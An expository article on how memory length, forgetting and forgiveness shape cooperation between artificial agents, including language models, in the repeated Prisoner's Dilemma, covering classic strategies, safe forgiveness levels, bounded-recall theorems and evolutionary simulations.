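# Perfect recall, forgetting and forgiveness in artificial agents

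## Forgiveness, forgetting and the records agents keep

An artificial agent that deals with the same partner many times can keep an exact log of everything the partner has done. Suppose two such agents, A and B, have cooperated for 50 rounds, and in round 51 a fault makes A defect when it was going to cooperate. Both agents log the defection, and the record will be as clear in round 500 as in round 52. A person in B's place would probably remember the episode less clearly after a while, or remember it and stop minding, but keeping a log produces neither change. Researchers in game theory, psychology and computer science have studied whether agents like these return to cooperating, and how much the log affects whether they do.

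The usual model for such cases is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round two players choose, at the same moment and without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. Defection is the choice that benefits the chooser at the partner's expense. The conventional payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points (A's points come first in each cell):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
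| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more in that round by defecting: 5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so two players who consider only the current round get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Studies use different numbers but rank the outcomes the same way. Repeating the game changes the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. To do this, the player needs some record of those moves.

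A's slip is one kind of noise, a term that covers both moves that go wrong by accident and moves that the partner misperceives. If B misperceives A's cooperation in round 51 as a defection, A's log shows the cooperative move while B's shows a defection that never happened. A verbatim record, meaning a complete and unaltered log of past moves, is therefore only as accurate as the observations entered in it, and it doesn't include intentions.

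Two measures recur in this literature. The cooperation rate is the share of all moves that are cooperative; after 51 rounds, A and B have cooperated in 101 of 102 moves, or 99 percent. The forgiveness rate is the probability that an agent cooperates after a defection, and it must always specify whose defection. Here, B's rate after a defection by A matters first. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) also counts it against an agent if it still defects after its partner has defected and then returned to cooperation. This captures whether an agent that retaliates once then makes peace, which the simple rate misses.

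### Four strategies and one accident

A strategy is a rule that picks a move for every possible history. Four of them come up again and again:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it answers a certain fraction of the partner's defections with cooperation, at random.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.
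- Always defect does what its name says.

The last of these could not have produced 50 rounds of cooperation, but the other three could. Suppose that A and B both follow the same one, that the game lasts 100 rounds, and that no second accident occurs. Simple arithmetic then gives the following results, taking one third as the forgiveness rate of generous tit-for-tat after a partner's defection:

| Strategy of both agents | What follows the accident | Points, A and B | Cooperation rate |
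|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | B defects from round 52, A from round 53, both to the end | 203 and 203 | 51% |
| Tit-for-tat | The agents take turns defecting, to the end | 275 and 275 | 75% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Two retaliations on average, then cooperation | About 300 and 297 | About 98.5% |

Unbroken cooperation would have earned each agent 300 points. The tit-for-tat row may look odd, since tit-for-tat is known for being forgiving. After A defects by mistake in round 51, B copies that defection in round 52, while A copies B's cooperation from round 51. They swap moves in round 53 and keep alternating until another mistake happens to stop the pattern. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does, but its forgiveness rate right after a partner's defection is zero, so when two copies play each other, neither can make the first conciliatory move.

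### Storage, access and response rule

The logs behind all three rows are identical up to round 51, so they cannot be the reason one pair finishes at 203 points and another close to 300. "Memory" is too broad a word here because it covers three separate things: storage, which is what the agent keeps; access, which is the part of that record the agent can see when it chooses; and the response rule, which is what the agent does with what it sees.

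*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, draws much the same division. *M*ₜ is everything the agent has stored by time *t*. A retrieval step *R* selects part of it, *m*ₜ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *Q*), based on what the agent currently observes (*o*ₜ) and its task (*Q*). A policy *π* then produces the action, *a*ₜ = *π*(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*). The defection of round 51 can therefore stay in *M*ₜ forever without affecting the agent's actions, either because *R* never returns it or because *π* gives it no weight.

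An agent can have access to far more than it uses. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) reports that every program in a set of computer tournaments had the full history of the interaction available when it chose its move. The winner, tit-for-tat, needed only one entry of that history. Generous tit-for-tat with a complete log would remember everything and still forgive. Some language models behave similarly. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined reasoning traces, the text a language model writes before it gives its decision. With 80 past rounds in view, some models mentioned defection in up to 90 percent of their traces and still cooperated at a high rate.

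The reverse is also possible: an agent can lose the event and stay hostile. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, study agents that see only the previous round. They describe each strategy by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each thing that can have happened in that round:

1. both players cooperated;
2. the agent cooperated and the partner defected;
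3. the agent defected and the partner cooperated;
4. both defected.

Tit-for-tat is then (1, 0, 1, 0), always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0), and grim trigger becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), which cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. If B uses grim trigger, it sees A's accidental defection in round 52 and defects. In round 53 B can no longer see the accident, but it sees its own defection from the round before, so it defects again. The same thing happens in every later round, so B is still defecting in round 60, although nothing it can see shows what started the quarrel.

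An agent needs very little memory to hold a grudge. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) study machines with at most two internal states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Grim trigger moves to the defecting state when its partner defects and never leaves it. A strategy they call Forgiver also moves to that state when its partner defects, but it defects only once and then returns to cooperating, whatever the partner has done in the meantime. Both machines store one bit. In the paper's version of the game, where players take turns, two copies of Forgiver recover from an accidental defection in three rounds, while two copies of grim trigger do not recover.

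Records still matter, because a response rule can only use the information it receives. A rule that counts defections, or looks for a pattern in them, may respond differently after eighty rounds than after ten. But the length of an agent's log alone is not enough to determine how forgiving the agent is.

### Windows, decay and deletion

"Forgetting" is as loose a word as "memory". *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) uses it both for removing entries, which changes what is stored, and for suppressing them, which changes what can be accessed. For A and B, it makes sense to distinguish three mechanisms, because each affects round 51 differently.

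A history window is the number of most recent rounds that an agent can see. The agent sees every round inside the window verbatim and nothing from before it. With a window of ten rounds, B sees the accident in full when it chooses its moves in rounds 52 to 61, and not at all in round 62. B can still see what the accident led to. If the two agents have been trading retaliations since round 52, the window in round 62 is full of them but no longer contains the accident that started them. A window may be a deliberate choice or the result of limited space. For example, Hu and colleagues mention that MemGPT, a memory system for language models, evicts the earliest messages when the model's input overflows.

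With decay, a memory's weight or its chance of being retrieved falls gradually as it ages. If each round multiplies the weight by 0.9, the accident counts for about 35 percent of its original weight after ten rounds and about half a percent after fifty, but it never vanishes completely. Decay also requires a mechanism that can use weights, such as a running score of the partner's reliability or a search that ranks memories before returning any. A plain list of moves can't represent decay because each entry is either on the list or not.

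Deletion removes chosen entries from the record, whatever their age. A designer could delete A's accident from both logs and leave the other 50 rounds alone, but would have to do so quickly. If B has retaliated in round 52 and the designer deletes only round 51, A's log shows 50 rounds of peace followed by an unprovoked attack. Deletion is also hard to undo. Hu and colleagues note that many memory systems avoid it as long as storage is cheap, because an entry the agent seldom needs may still prove essential.

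### How a language model comes to have a record

The simple strategies above have memory built into their definitions. Many of the agents in recent experiments are language models, whose memory of a game has to be supplied from outside. A language model computes its reply from its parameters, which are numbers fixed by training, and the text it receives, called the prompt. Training may have taught the model a good deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't have taught it what A did in round 51, so the prompt has to include that information every time the model chooses a move.

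According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the standard interface to the company's Claude models is stateless, so a developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. A newer option, still in a test phase, lets the company's servers hold the conversation between requests, but it expires five minutes after the last one. Developers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves. An agent built this way therefore has whatever record of its past the designer supplies, whether or not that record is accurate.

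The prompt that Liu and colleagues used gives the model the current round number, the rules of the game and the 99 percent probability that another round will follow. It also lists past rounds, with the moves and payoff for each. The researchers tested nine different lengths for this list, between 0 and 80 rounds, in games that could run to 500 rounds. When the length is 0, the prompt for round 400 includes the round number but no information about the previous 399 rounds.

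Other teams studying much the same game have made different choices about how much history to show the model. Fontana and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds, tried history windows of several sizes, and compared a ten-round window with the full history. According to the prompt in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the model will receive the history of all previous rounds. When two such studies reach different conclusions about how forgiving language models are, the first thing to check is how much history each one showed the model.

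Older models, at least, can make mistakes about a game even when the full log is in their prompt. Fontana and colleagues quizzed Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old, on the games they were playing, asking, for example, which action a player had taken in round 5. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 percent of the time. Llama 2 did markedly worse at working out the players' point totals until the researchers added running totals to the prompt.

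In the experiments described here, the record is text, but agent memory can take other forms. Hu and colleagues distinguish three: explicit units such as pieces of text, which they call the most common form; changes to the model's parameters; and internal numerical states that persist between steps. An agent with either of the last two could retain a trace of round 51 that someone reading its prompt would not find.

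### Two questions

Designers who decide what their agents recall need to know how recall affects them. Liu and colleagues contrast human memory, which compresses and loses the past, with the dense transcripts that artificial agents work from, and ask whether a perfect record must lead to unforgiving retaliation. In their experiments, longer visible histories lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, so the worry has some basis. Testing whether exact recall itself makes agents unforgiving requires changing the record while keeping the response rule fixed. This is trivial with tit-for-tat but much harder with a language model, because nobody has written its rule down and the way it reasons may itself change as the prompt gets longer.

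The other question is whether built-in forgetting helps cooperation or invites exploitation. Forgetting might have spared A and B a long quarrel over an accident, but it also reduces the penalty for defecting. Under generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of one third, A finished with about 300 points, just what it would have had without the accident. Had both agents forgiven any more often, A would have finished above 300 and would have gained by repeating the accident on purpose. A record that expires creates a similar opening, because the partner can defect, cooperate until the entry is gone, and defect again. Whether the partner gains from this depends on what the other agent does while it can still see the entry.

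## What repeated-game theory says about memory and forgiveness

An agent without any record cannot reciprocate. Its chance of cooperating in round 52 is the same whatever its partner did in round 51, so the partner risks nothing by defecting. Tit-for-tat requires a record of only one past move. Game theory has no general law that agents forgive less as their records grow beyond that minimum. A longer record can make an agent harsher or more tolerant, or change nothing, depending on the rule it uses to respond.

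### What noise does to tit-for-tat

In a long game accidents keep happening, and they lower tit-for-tat's score more than the single wrong move in the example of A and B suggests. Suppose every move has a small chance of coming out as its opposite. Two tit-for-tat agents are then always in one of three patterns. They both cooperate and earn 3 points each per round, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 each, or they both defect and earn 1 each. Each pattern continues until an accident interrupts it.

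An accident during mutual cooperation starts the alternation. So does an accident during mutual defection, when one agent cooperates by mistake. During the alternation, one agent is about to cooperate and the other is about to defect. If the defection goes wrong, both cooperate from then on, and if the cooperative move goes wrong, both defect. These two mishaps are equally likely. Every accident therefore ends a spell of mutual cooperation, but only every second accident during the alternation starts a new one, so in the long run the alternation takes up twice as many rounds as mutual cooperation. By the same reasoning it takes up twice as many as mutual defection. The average payoff is

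¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, write this as (*R* + *S* + *T* + *P*)/4. In the standard notation, *R* (3) is the reward for mutual cooperation, *T* (5) is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, *P* (1) is the punishment for mutual defection, and *S* (0) is the exploited cooperator's payoff.

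The error rate does not affect the result, only how soon the decline begins. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that two tit-for-tat players end up earning exactly what two random players would. Long memory does not cause this failure, because the agents look back only one move.

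### How much forgiveness is safe

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, but not enough for the partner to exploit. The limit follows from two calculations a selfish partner might make. Let *q* be the probability that the agent forgives a defection by its partner, and suppose that the agent always answers cooperation with cooperation.

A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains *T* − *R* = 2 points in that round. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs the partner *R* − *S* = 3 points. The detour doesn't pay as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − *q*), so *q* can be at most 1/3. A partner who defects in every round earns 5 points whenever the agent forgives and 1 point otherwise, and this is no better than steady cooperation as long as 5*q* + (1 − *q*) ≤ 3, so *q* can be at most 1/2. The agent has to respect both limits:

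*q* = min[1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)] = min[1/3, 1/2] = 1/3.

*Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, a lecture on work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, gives this formula for the optimal level of forgiveness. In their simulations, populations evolve to near that level and then stop changing.

The probability of forgiving a defection, *q*, also determines how long a quarrel lasts. If *q* = 1/3, B retaliates after A's accident with probability 2/3. If B does, A retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, and so on, so the expected number of retaliations is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2. In general it is (1 − *q*)/*q*, or nine if the agents forgive only one defection in ten. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, two agents with *q* = 1/3 average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat.

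Forgiving at random ignores the log's information about who defected without cause. Boerlijst and colleagues study contrite tit-for-tat, a strategy that uses this information. Each player has a good or bad standing. An unprovoked defection puts a player in bad standing, cooperating restores good standing, and a player in good standing who retaliates against one in bad standing stays in good standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. After A's accident, B retaliates once in round 52 while A cooperates, and in round 53 both cooperate again. But this works only if the two agents agree about what happened. If B mistakes A's cooperation for defection, B retaliates against an agent that considers itself in good standing, and the two start alternating defections, as they would under tit-for-tat.

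A strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, recovers from both kinds of error. After an accidental defection, both agents defect once, and because their moves then match, they return to cooperation. Pavlov is weak at deterring defection, however. Against a partner who always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as it would earn by cooperating.

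### Longer windows under two response rules

All the strategies so far look back one round. To see what a longer view does, let A and B each see the partner's last *k* moves and follow one of two rules. Under the zero-tolerance rule, an agent defects whenever those moves contain a defection. Under the majority rule, it cooperates whenever more than half of them were cooperative. At *k* = 1 both rules are tit-for-tat. After 50 rounds of cooperation, A defects by accident in round 51, and no other move goes wrong:

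| Rule | Agent | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, *k* = 1 | A | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| | B | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Zero tolerance, *k* = 2 | A | D | C | D | D | D | D |
| | B | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Majority, *k* = 3 | A | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| | B | C | C | C | C | C | C |

With zero tolerance and *k* = 2, B retaliates in round 52, just as it would under tit-for-tat. In round 53 B can still see the accident, so it defects again, while A sees B's retaliation and defects too. By round 54 the accident has dropped out of B's window, but A's defection from round 53 is now in it. New defections keep replacing old ones in both windows, so neither agent ever again sees two cooperative moves in a row. Any longer window has the same effect.

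Under the majority rule with *k* = 3, B looks at A's moves in rounds 49 to 51, finds that two of the three were cooperative, and cooperates, so cooperation recovers immediately. But a longer window does not always make the rule more forgiving. With *k* = 1, an accident leads to endless alternation. With *k* = 2, "more than half" means both moves, so the rule is the same as zero tolerance and one accident leads to permanent defection.

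The three-move version does not tolerate two slips in a row. If A slips in rounds 51 and 52, B defects in rounds 53 and 54, A answers in rounds 55 and 56, and the alternation returns, now with defections in pairs. The rule is also easy to exploit. A partner who deliberately defects every third round always has two cooperative moves among the last three, so the agent never retaliates. The partner averages 3.67 points per round, and the agent following the rule averages 2.

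Tit-for-two-tats, an older strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row, has a similar problem. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026), a study of strategies with one and two rounds of memory, reports that tit-for-two-tats resists exploitation while forgiving more than tit-for-tat under noise.

 The resistance is only partial: a partner who defects in every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points.

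### Long memory that is both forgiving and safe

Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out how forgiving an agent with a longer memory can be without becoming exploitable. They used the donation game, a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*. They looked for "partner" strategies, which are never the first to defect and never let an opponent earn more than it would from full cooperation.

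The clearest result concerns agents that count the partner's defections in the last *n* rounds and ignore their order. Such an agent is a partner if it always cooperates when the count is zero, and if its probability of cooperating after *k* defections is at most

1 − (*k*/*n*) × (*c*/*b*).

Each defection an agent sees must lower this ceiling on its probability of cooperating by *c*/(*nb*), where *n* is the number of moves it sees, *b* is the benefit of cooperation and *c* is the cost. If the benefit is twice the cost, an agent that sees one move can forgive a defection at most half the time. An agent that sees ten can cooperate with a probability of at most 95 percent if one of them was a defection, and at most 50 percent if all ten were.

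The total punishment is the same for both windows, although the longer one looks far more forgiving. A defection saves the defector *c* and stays in view for *n* rounds. In each of those rounds it reduces the expected benefit from the partner by *b* × *c*/(*nb*) = *c*/*n*, for a total of *c*. The agent with ten moves in view spreads this punishment over ten rounds, while the agent with one move in view delivers it in a single round. If both players use the most generous safe rule and the benefit is twice the cost, one accident leads to one retaliation on average, whatever the window length.

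In simulations of strategies that remembered one to three rounds, Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory raised cooperation noticeably when strategies could respond to the order of moves, but hardly at all when they could respond only to counts of moves. *Cooperation in Society* (2024), a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology press statement about the study, extends this finding to groups that consider the entire history of their collaboration. The simulations support that only weakly, because they tested memories of at most three rounds.

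If an agent responds only to its partner's last *n* moves, the partner can do as well as possible by tracking only those *n* moves. A complete log gives the partner no further advantage, because the older entries no longer affect what the agent will do.

### Theorems on bounded recall

Economists have also asked which outcomes are possible when players have limited memory. They start from the folk theorem, which concerns equilibria, or combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) notes that the theorem assumes players observe every move perfectly and have unlimited recall.

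Much of the folk theorem survives without unlimited recall. In *Repeated games with one-memory*, Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) proved a version for patient players who remember only the previous round and have a rich set of possible moves. With a continuous range of moves, a player can contribute slightly more or slightly less, and the difference can carry information about earlier rounds. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two moves, so players can't make such small adjustments. Games with two players must also meet an extra condition on punishments, and Barlo and colleagues give examples in which one round of memory is not enough. Their later paper, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (2016), shows that sufficiently patient players can approximate the folk theorem's payoffs with some finite memory.

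These results show that cooperation is possible with short memory, but they don't predict that players will cooperate. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whether or not players have a long record of past play.

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, wanted a stronger result, in which every equilibrium is cooperative. Their theorem comes closest to showing that forgetting helps. It applies to games with common interests, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. In their simplest example, each player gets 2 points if they coordinate on one action, 1 point if they coordinate on another, and nothing otherwise. Even here, rational players can get stuck at 1 point each, since neither gains by switching alone.

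The players can escape the bad outcome if each believes that the other is almost certainly rational but allows a small chance that it is an automaton following a fixed strategy. Suppose one player departs from the bad outcome and keeps choosing the better action. The other concludes that it faces an automaton and experiments to find out which kind. Once it has learned that the automaton always chooses the better action, its best reply is to do the same, and both get 2 points. Since one player could profit by starting this process, the bad outcome is not an equilibrium under these beliefs.

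Experimenting is safe only if the automaton cannot punish it forever. Aumann and Sorin therefore assume that the automata respond only to a fixed number of the partner's most recent moves. They write that "People must be willing to forget past grievances", but then correct this to say that rational people are less likely to cooperate in a culture where *irrational* people have long memories. The correction is needed because the rational players in the model forget nothing and are helped instead by a belief about how long a possible automaton could hold a past move against them.

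A limit on recall excludes grim trigger, but a limit on the automata's complexity would not, because grim trigger has only two internal states. Aumann and Sorin count only memory of the partner's moves, not of the agent's own, and by that measure grim trigger has unlimited recall.

The theorem also requires that the doubt extend to every automaton that repeats a single action, and that the equilibria involve no randomizing. More importantly, it does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where A's best outcome is to defect while B cooperates. For that game, Aumann and Sorin report a 1978 calculation by Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave. They allowed each player to respond only to the partner's previous move, which leaves eight strategies, and repeatedly eliminated any strategy that never did better than some alternative and sometimes did worse. Only tit-for-tat remained. The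 calculation assumed no noise, and nobody had a theoretical explanation for the result at the time.

### The case against forgetting

A threat to punish deters only if the punishment costs more than the defection gains, and forgetting shortens the punishment. Suppose A and B respond to any defection by both defecting for *m* rounds, after which they forget the matter and cooperate again. Defecting gains A 2 points at once and then costs 2 points in each round of punishment. If *w* is the probability that another round will follow, the threat works when *w* + *w*² + … + *w*ᵐ is at least 1:

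| Rounds of punishment | Smallest *w* that deters defection |
|---|---|
| 1 | No value below 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

The objection to forgetting is sound, but it has limited force in long relationships. A one-round punishment of this kind always fails to deter defection, while three rounds deter it almost as well as an unlimited grudge. With a 99 percent chance of another round, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a defector gains 2 points and then loses nearly 4 over two rounds of punishment.

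Forgiving strategies are more vulnerable when players discount the future heavily. Suppose, with the same 99 percent, that a player gives all later payoffs half weight. By its own estimate, this player would lose 99 points by defecting against grim trigger, so it cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, it would lose about 1.5 points by defecting once and then cooperating, less than the 2 it gains, so it defects. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (2025) similarly reports, from theory and simulations, that an extra preference for immediate payoffs makes cooperation harder to sustain with tit-for-tat and its more forgiving variants but has no significant effect with grim trigger. Zagorsky and colleagues add that partners can exploit forgiving strategies when cooperation is worth too little, and that these strategies do badly in a population full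 of exploiters even when cooperation is valuable.

Grim trigger deters defection by threatening permanent punishment, but a mistaken move can also trigger that punishment. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and then all but disappears. An agent in a noisy setting does better with a punishment just large enough to make defection unprofitable, and the forgiveness rate of 1/3 comes from this condition.

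Forgetting can also support cooperation through harsher threats rather than forgiveness. Thomadsen and Bhardwaj (2011), in *Cooperation in games with forgetfulness*, model companies whose managers forget. They find that forgetting weakens deterrence, as expected, but that under some conditions it also makes severe punishments credible when players with perfect recall would not carry them out. Cooperation then becomes possible where perfect recall would rule it out.

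*Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies expiring records in a large population of lenders and borrowers, in which each pair meets only once. Borrowers can default on purpose, but sometimes they cannot avoid it. Their only reason to repay is that they might be refused future loans. Each lender cares only about whether the current loan will be profitable, so unlike A and B, no lender has a personal reason to punish an old default.

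If lenders can see a borrower's entire history, they can sustain lending by refusing loans for a set period after a default and then lending again. Suppose instead that lenders see an exact record of only the last four periods. A borrower whose default is four periods old will have a clean record next period, so this borrower has the same reason to repay as someone who never defaulted. A lender can see this and grants the loan. Exclusion therefore lasts only three periods, which puts borrowers with a three-period-old default in the same position, so lenders lend to them as well. The argument repeats until no exclusion is left. Borrowers then have no reason to repay, and lenders stop lending. The proof covers exact records of any fixed length from two periods up, and considers only equilibria that survive small random changes in the players' payoffs.

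A less precise record solves the problem. Bhaskar and Thomas let lenders see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last several periods. Borrowers who defaulted recently still have most of their exclusion ahead of them, so another default extends it only slightly, and they are likely to default again. Lenders can no longer distinguish them from borrowers whose exclusion is almost over. Suppose that defaults stay on record for four periods, that only borrowers in the last of the four would repay, and that a lender gains 1 if the borrower intends to repay and loses 1 otherwise. A loan to a random borrower with a bad record then loses 0.5 on average, so lenders refuse, and the threat of exclusion remains credible. When loans are very profitable, lenders may be tempted to lend anyway, and preventing this can require a longer exclusion than is needed to make borrowers repay.

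## Computer simulations of agents that forget

Theory can show that a forgiving rule is safe but not that agents will adopt it, so researchers study adoption with evolutionary simulations. A typical simulation starts with agents that follow different hand-written rules. The agents play many rounds of a social dilemma, and in the next generation more agents follow the rules that earned more points. This cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

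Simulations that give such agents limited or faulty memories have produced conflicting results. In one model, agents cooperate most when they remember 5 to 10 rounds, and less when they remember more. In another, longer memory makes cooperation easier to sustain. In a third, cooperation reaches 98 percent when nobody forgets anything and drops as forgetting increases. Much of the conflict, though not all, comes from differences between the models in what the agents forget, what they assume in place of a missing memory, how often moves go wrong, and whether agents can refuse a partner.

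### The punishment trap

*Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, 2012) provides the most direct evidence for limiting agents' memory. Its agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors on a network. They learn how others have behaved from their own and their neighbors' experience, but each agent can process only its last *h* interactions. Cooperation did not emerge in the long run when *h* was too small. Societies could become largely cooperative when *h* was around 5 to 10 periods, but more memory than that was harmful. The working-paper version (Mengel, Horvath and Kovářík, 2010) adds that evolution selected among altruists, defectors and conditional cooperators. Cooperation required local interaction, reputation and limited memory together.

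One possible reason for the harm is a punishment trap, in which agents keep punishing each other because their records are full of earlier punishments. Two zero-tolerance agents fall into lasting mutual defection after one accident if each sees at least the last two rounds. To get out, each agent must see a whole window of cooperative moves by the other. Since both are defecting, the first of those moves can only come from further accidents. Longer windows make escape harder, because a window of *h* rounds requires at least 2*h* accidents in the right places, or four for a window of two rounds and 20 for a window of ten. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, the chance that four particular moves all go wrong is one in 100 million.

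With a milder rule, a long window delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) simulates two agents that choose how much to cooperate, responding to a moving average of each other's past behavior. One agent cuts its cooperation from 15 to 5 for one period. The pair returned to full cooperation three periods later with a one-period window, but had only partly recovered after ten periods with a ten-period window. Some of the language models that Liu and colleagues tested similarly cooperated most with windows of five rounds or fewer, and less as the window grew.

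Agents can also avoid the trap by changing their response rule without changing their memory. Zagorsky and colleagues let all 26 strategies with one or two internal states compete in games of 100 rounds, with errors in 5 percent of moves and a benefit of cooperation three times its cost. They ran the simulation from 10,000 random starting mixtures of these strategies. In 77 percent of runs, the population settled into a cooperative alliance in which Forgiver, the strategy that retaliates once and then makes peace, had a share of about 83 percent. Grim Trigger took over in 18 percent of runs and Always Defect in 5 percent.

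Forgiver succeeded because of its payoffs. Two Forgivers earned about 175 points each, out of the 200 possible with error-free cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players earned 105 each, and two grim triggers earned 28 each. An agent that always defects earned 148 points against a Forgiver, less than Forgivers earned from each other, so it could not invade a population of Forgivers.

Noise makes forgiveness necessary, but it also makes it more expensive. In an endless game, always defect cannot invade Forgiver as long as

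*b*/*c* > (2 + *ε* − *ε*²)/(1 − 2*ε*),

where *b* is the benefit of cooperation, *c* its cost and *ε* the error rate. The benefit has to be 2.05 times the cost if 1 percent of moves go wrong, 2.28 times at 5 percent and 2.61 times at 10 percent. In the simulations with a benefit of only twice the cost, a Forgiver-led alliance emerged in 33 percent of cases and grim trigger won in 52 percent. Zagorsky and colleagues did not vary the length of memory, so their results support forgiveness without showing that forgetting helps.

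### Longer memory as a better deterrent

Stewart and Plotkin, in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (2016), reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Horváth and colleagues. Their agents play a public-goods game, in which players can contribute to a pool whose proceeds all players share equally. An agent's chance of contributing depends on how often it and the others contributed in the last *m* rounds. Stewart and Plotkin worked out what proportion of cooperative strategies could resist invasion by any uncooperative mutant, and did the same for strategies that lead to permanent defection. They checked the results by drawing a million strategies and testing them against 100,000 random mutants.

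In two-player games, longer memory raised the proportion of resistant strategies that were cooperative. Agents with longer memories can punish a partner who defects only rarely, which makes occasional cheating less profitable. Agents in a population of defectors can't use memory to the same effect, because they would defect against a rare cooperator anyway.

Stewart and Plotkin also let memory evolve, in populations of ten agents that started with one round of memory. When the agents played in pairs, memory grew and cooperators displaced defectors, even though the benefit of cooperating was only 1.2 times the cost. Longer memory increased the number of cooperative strategies that could last, but did not make any single strategy unbeatable.

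The model favors vigilance because it assumes that no move goes wrong, which leaves out the main drawback of vigilance. Under that assumption, a population of these cooperative strategies stays at full cooperation forever. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) likewise reports that longer memory supports cooperation in endless games without errors. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) also finds that cooperation seems to need more memory than rivalry does. It mentions an opposing prediction from studies of learning between two players, in which simpler and less cooperative strategies invade cooperative ones with long memories.

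### What fills the gap

An agent that has forgotten its partner's last move still has to choose one of its own, so a model of forgetting must specify what the agent assumes instead. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent forgets the last move in one round out of five. Its behavior then depends on how it fills the gap:

| What the agent assumes | Defects against a steady cooperator | Cooperates with a steady defector |
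|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0% | 20% |
| Defection | 20% | 0% |
| A random move | 10% | 10% |
| The opposite of the real move | 20% | 20% |
| The last move it does remember | 0% | 0% |

An agent that forgets 20 percent of its partner's moves, and assumes those moves were cooperative, behaves exactly like generous tit-for-tat with a 20 percent forgiveness rate after a defection. The same safety limit applies, so with the conventional payoffs the agent can forget up to a third of its partner's defections without exceeding it. An agent that assumes defection when it forgets, or guesses, sometimes retaliates against a partner that cooperated, which can start a cycle of retaliation.

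Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018), in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting*, compared two of these assumptions. They simulated 90 agents, ten for each of nine rules, among them always defect, grim trigger and several relatives of tit-for-tat. Each agent played 100 rounds, spread over ten partners, and the population evolved for 250 generations. An agent remembered an interaction with probability

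*p* = *λ*(*k* + 1)^−*ψ*,

where *k* is the number of interactions since then, *λ* sets the starting level and *ψ* the speed of decay. With values estimated from human memory (*λ* = 0.87, *ψ* = 0.22), the probability is about 52 percent after nine other interactions.

The cooperation rate peaked at 98 percent when agents forgot nothing. Averaged over all conditions, it was 17 percent when agents filled gaps with random guesses and 62 percent when they used the last interaction they remembered. Agents treated the random guesses as real history, so a grim trigger player could start defecting permanently in response to a defection that never happened. Forgetting was the only source of accidental moves in the simulation, so exact recall had no drawback because it left agents with no accidents to hold against each other.

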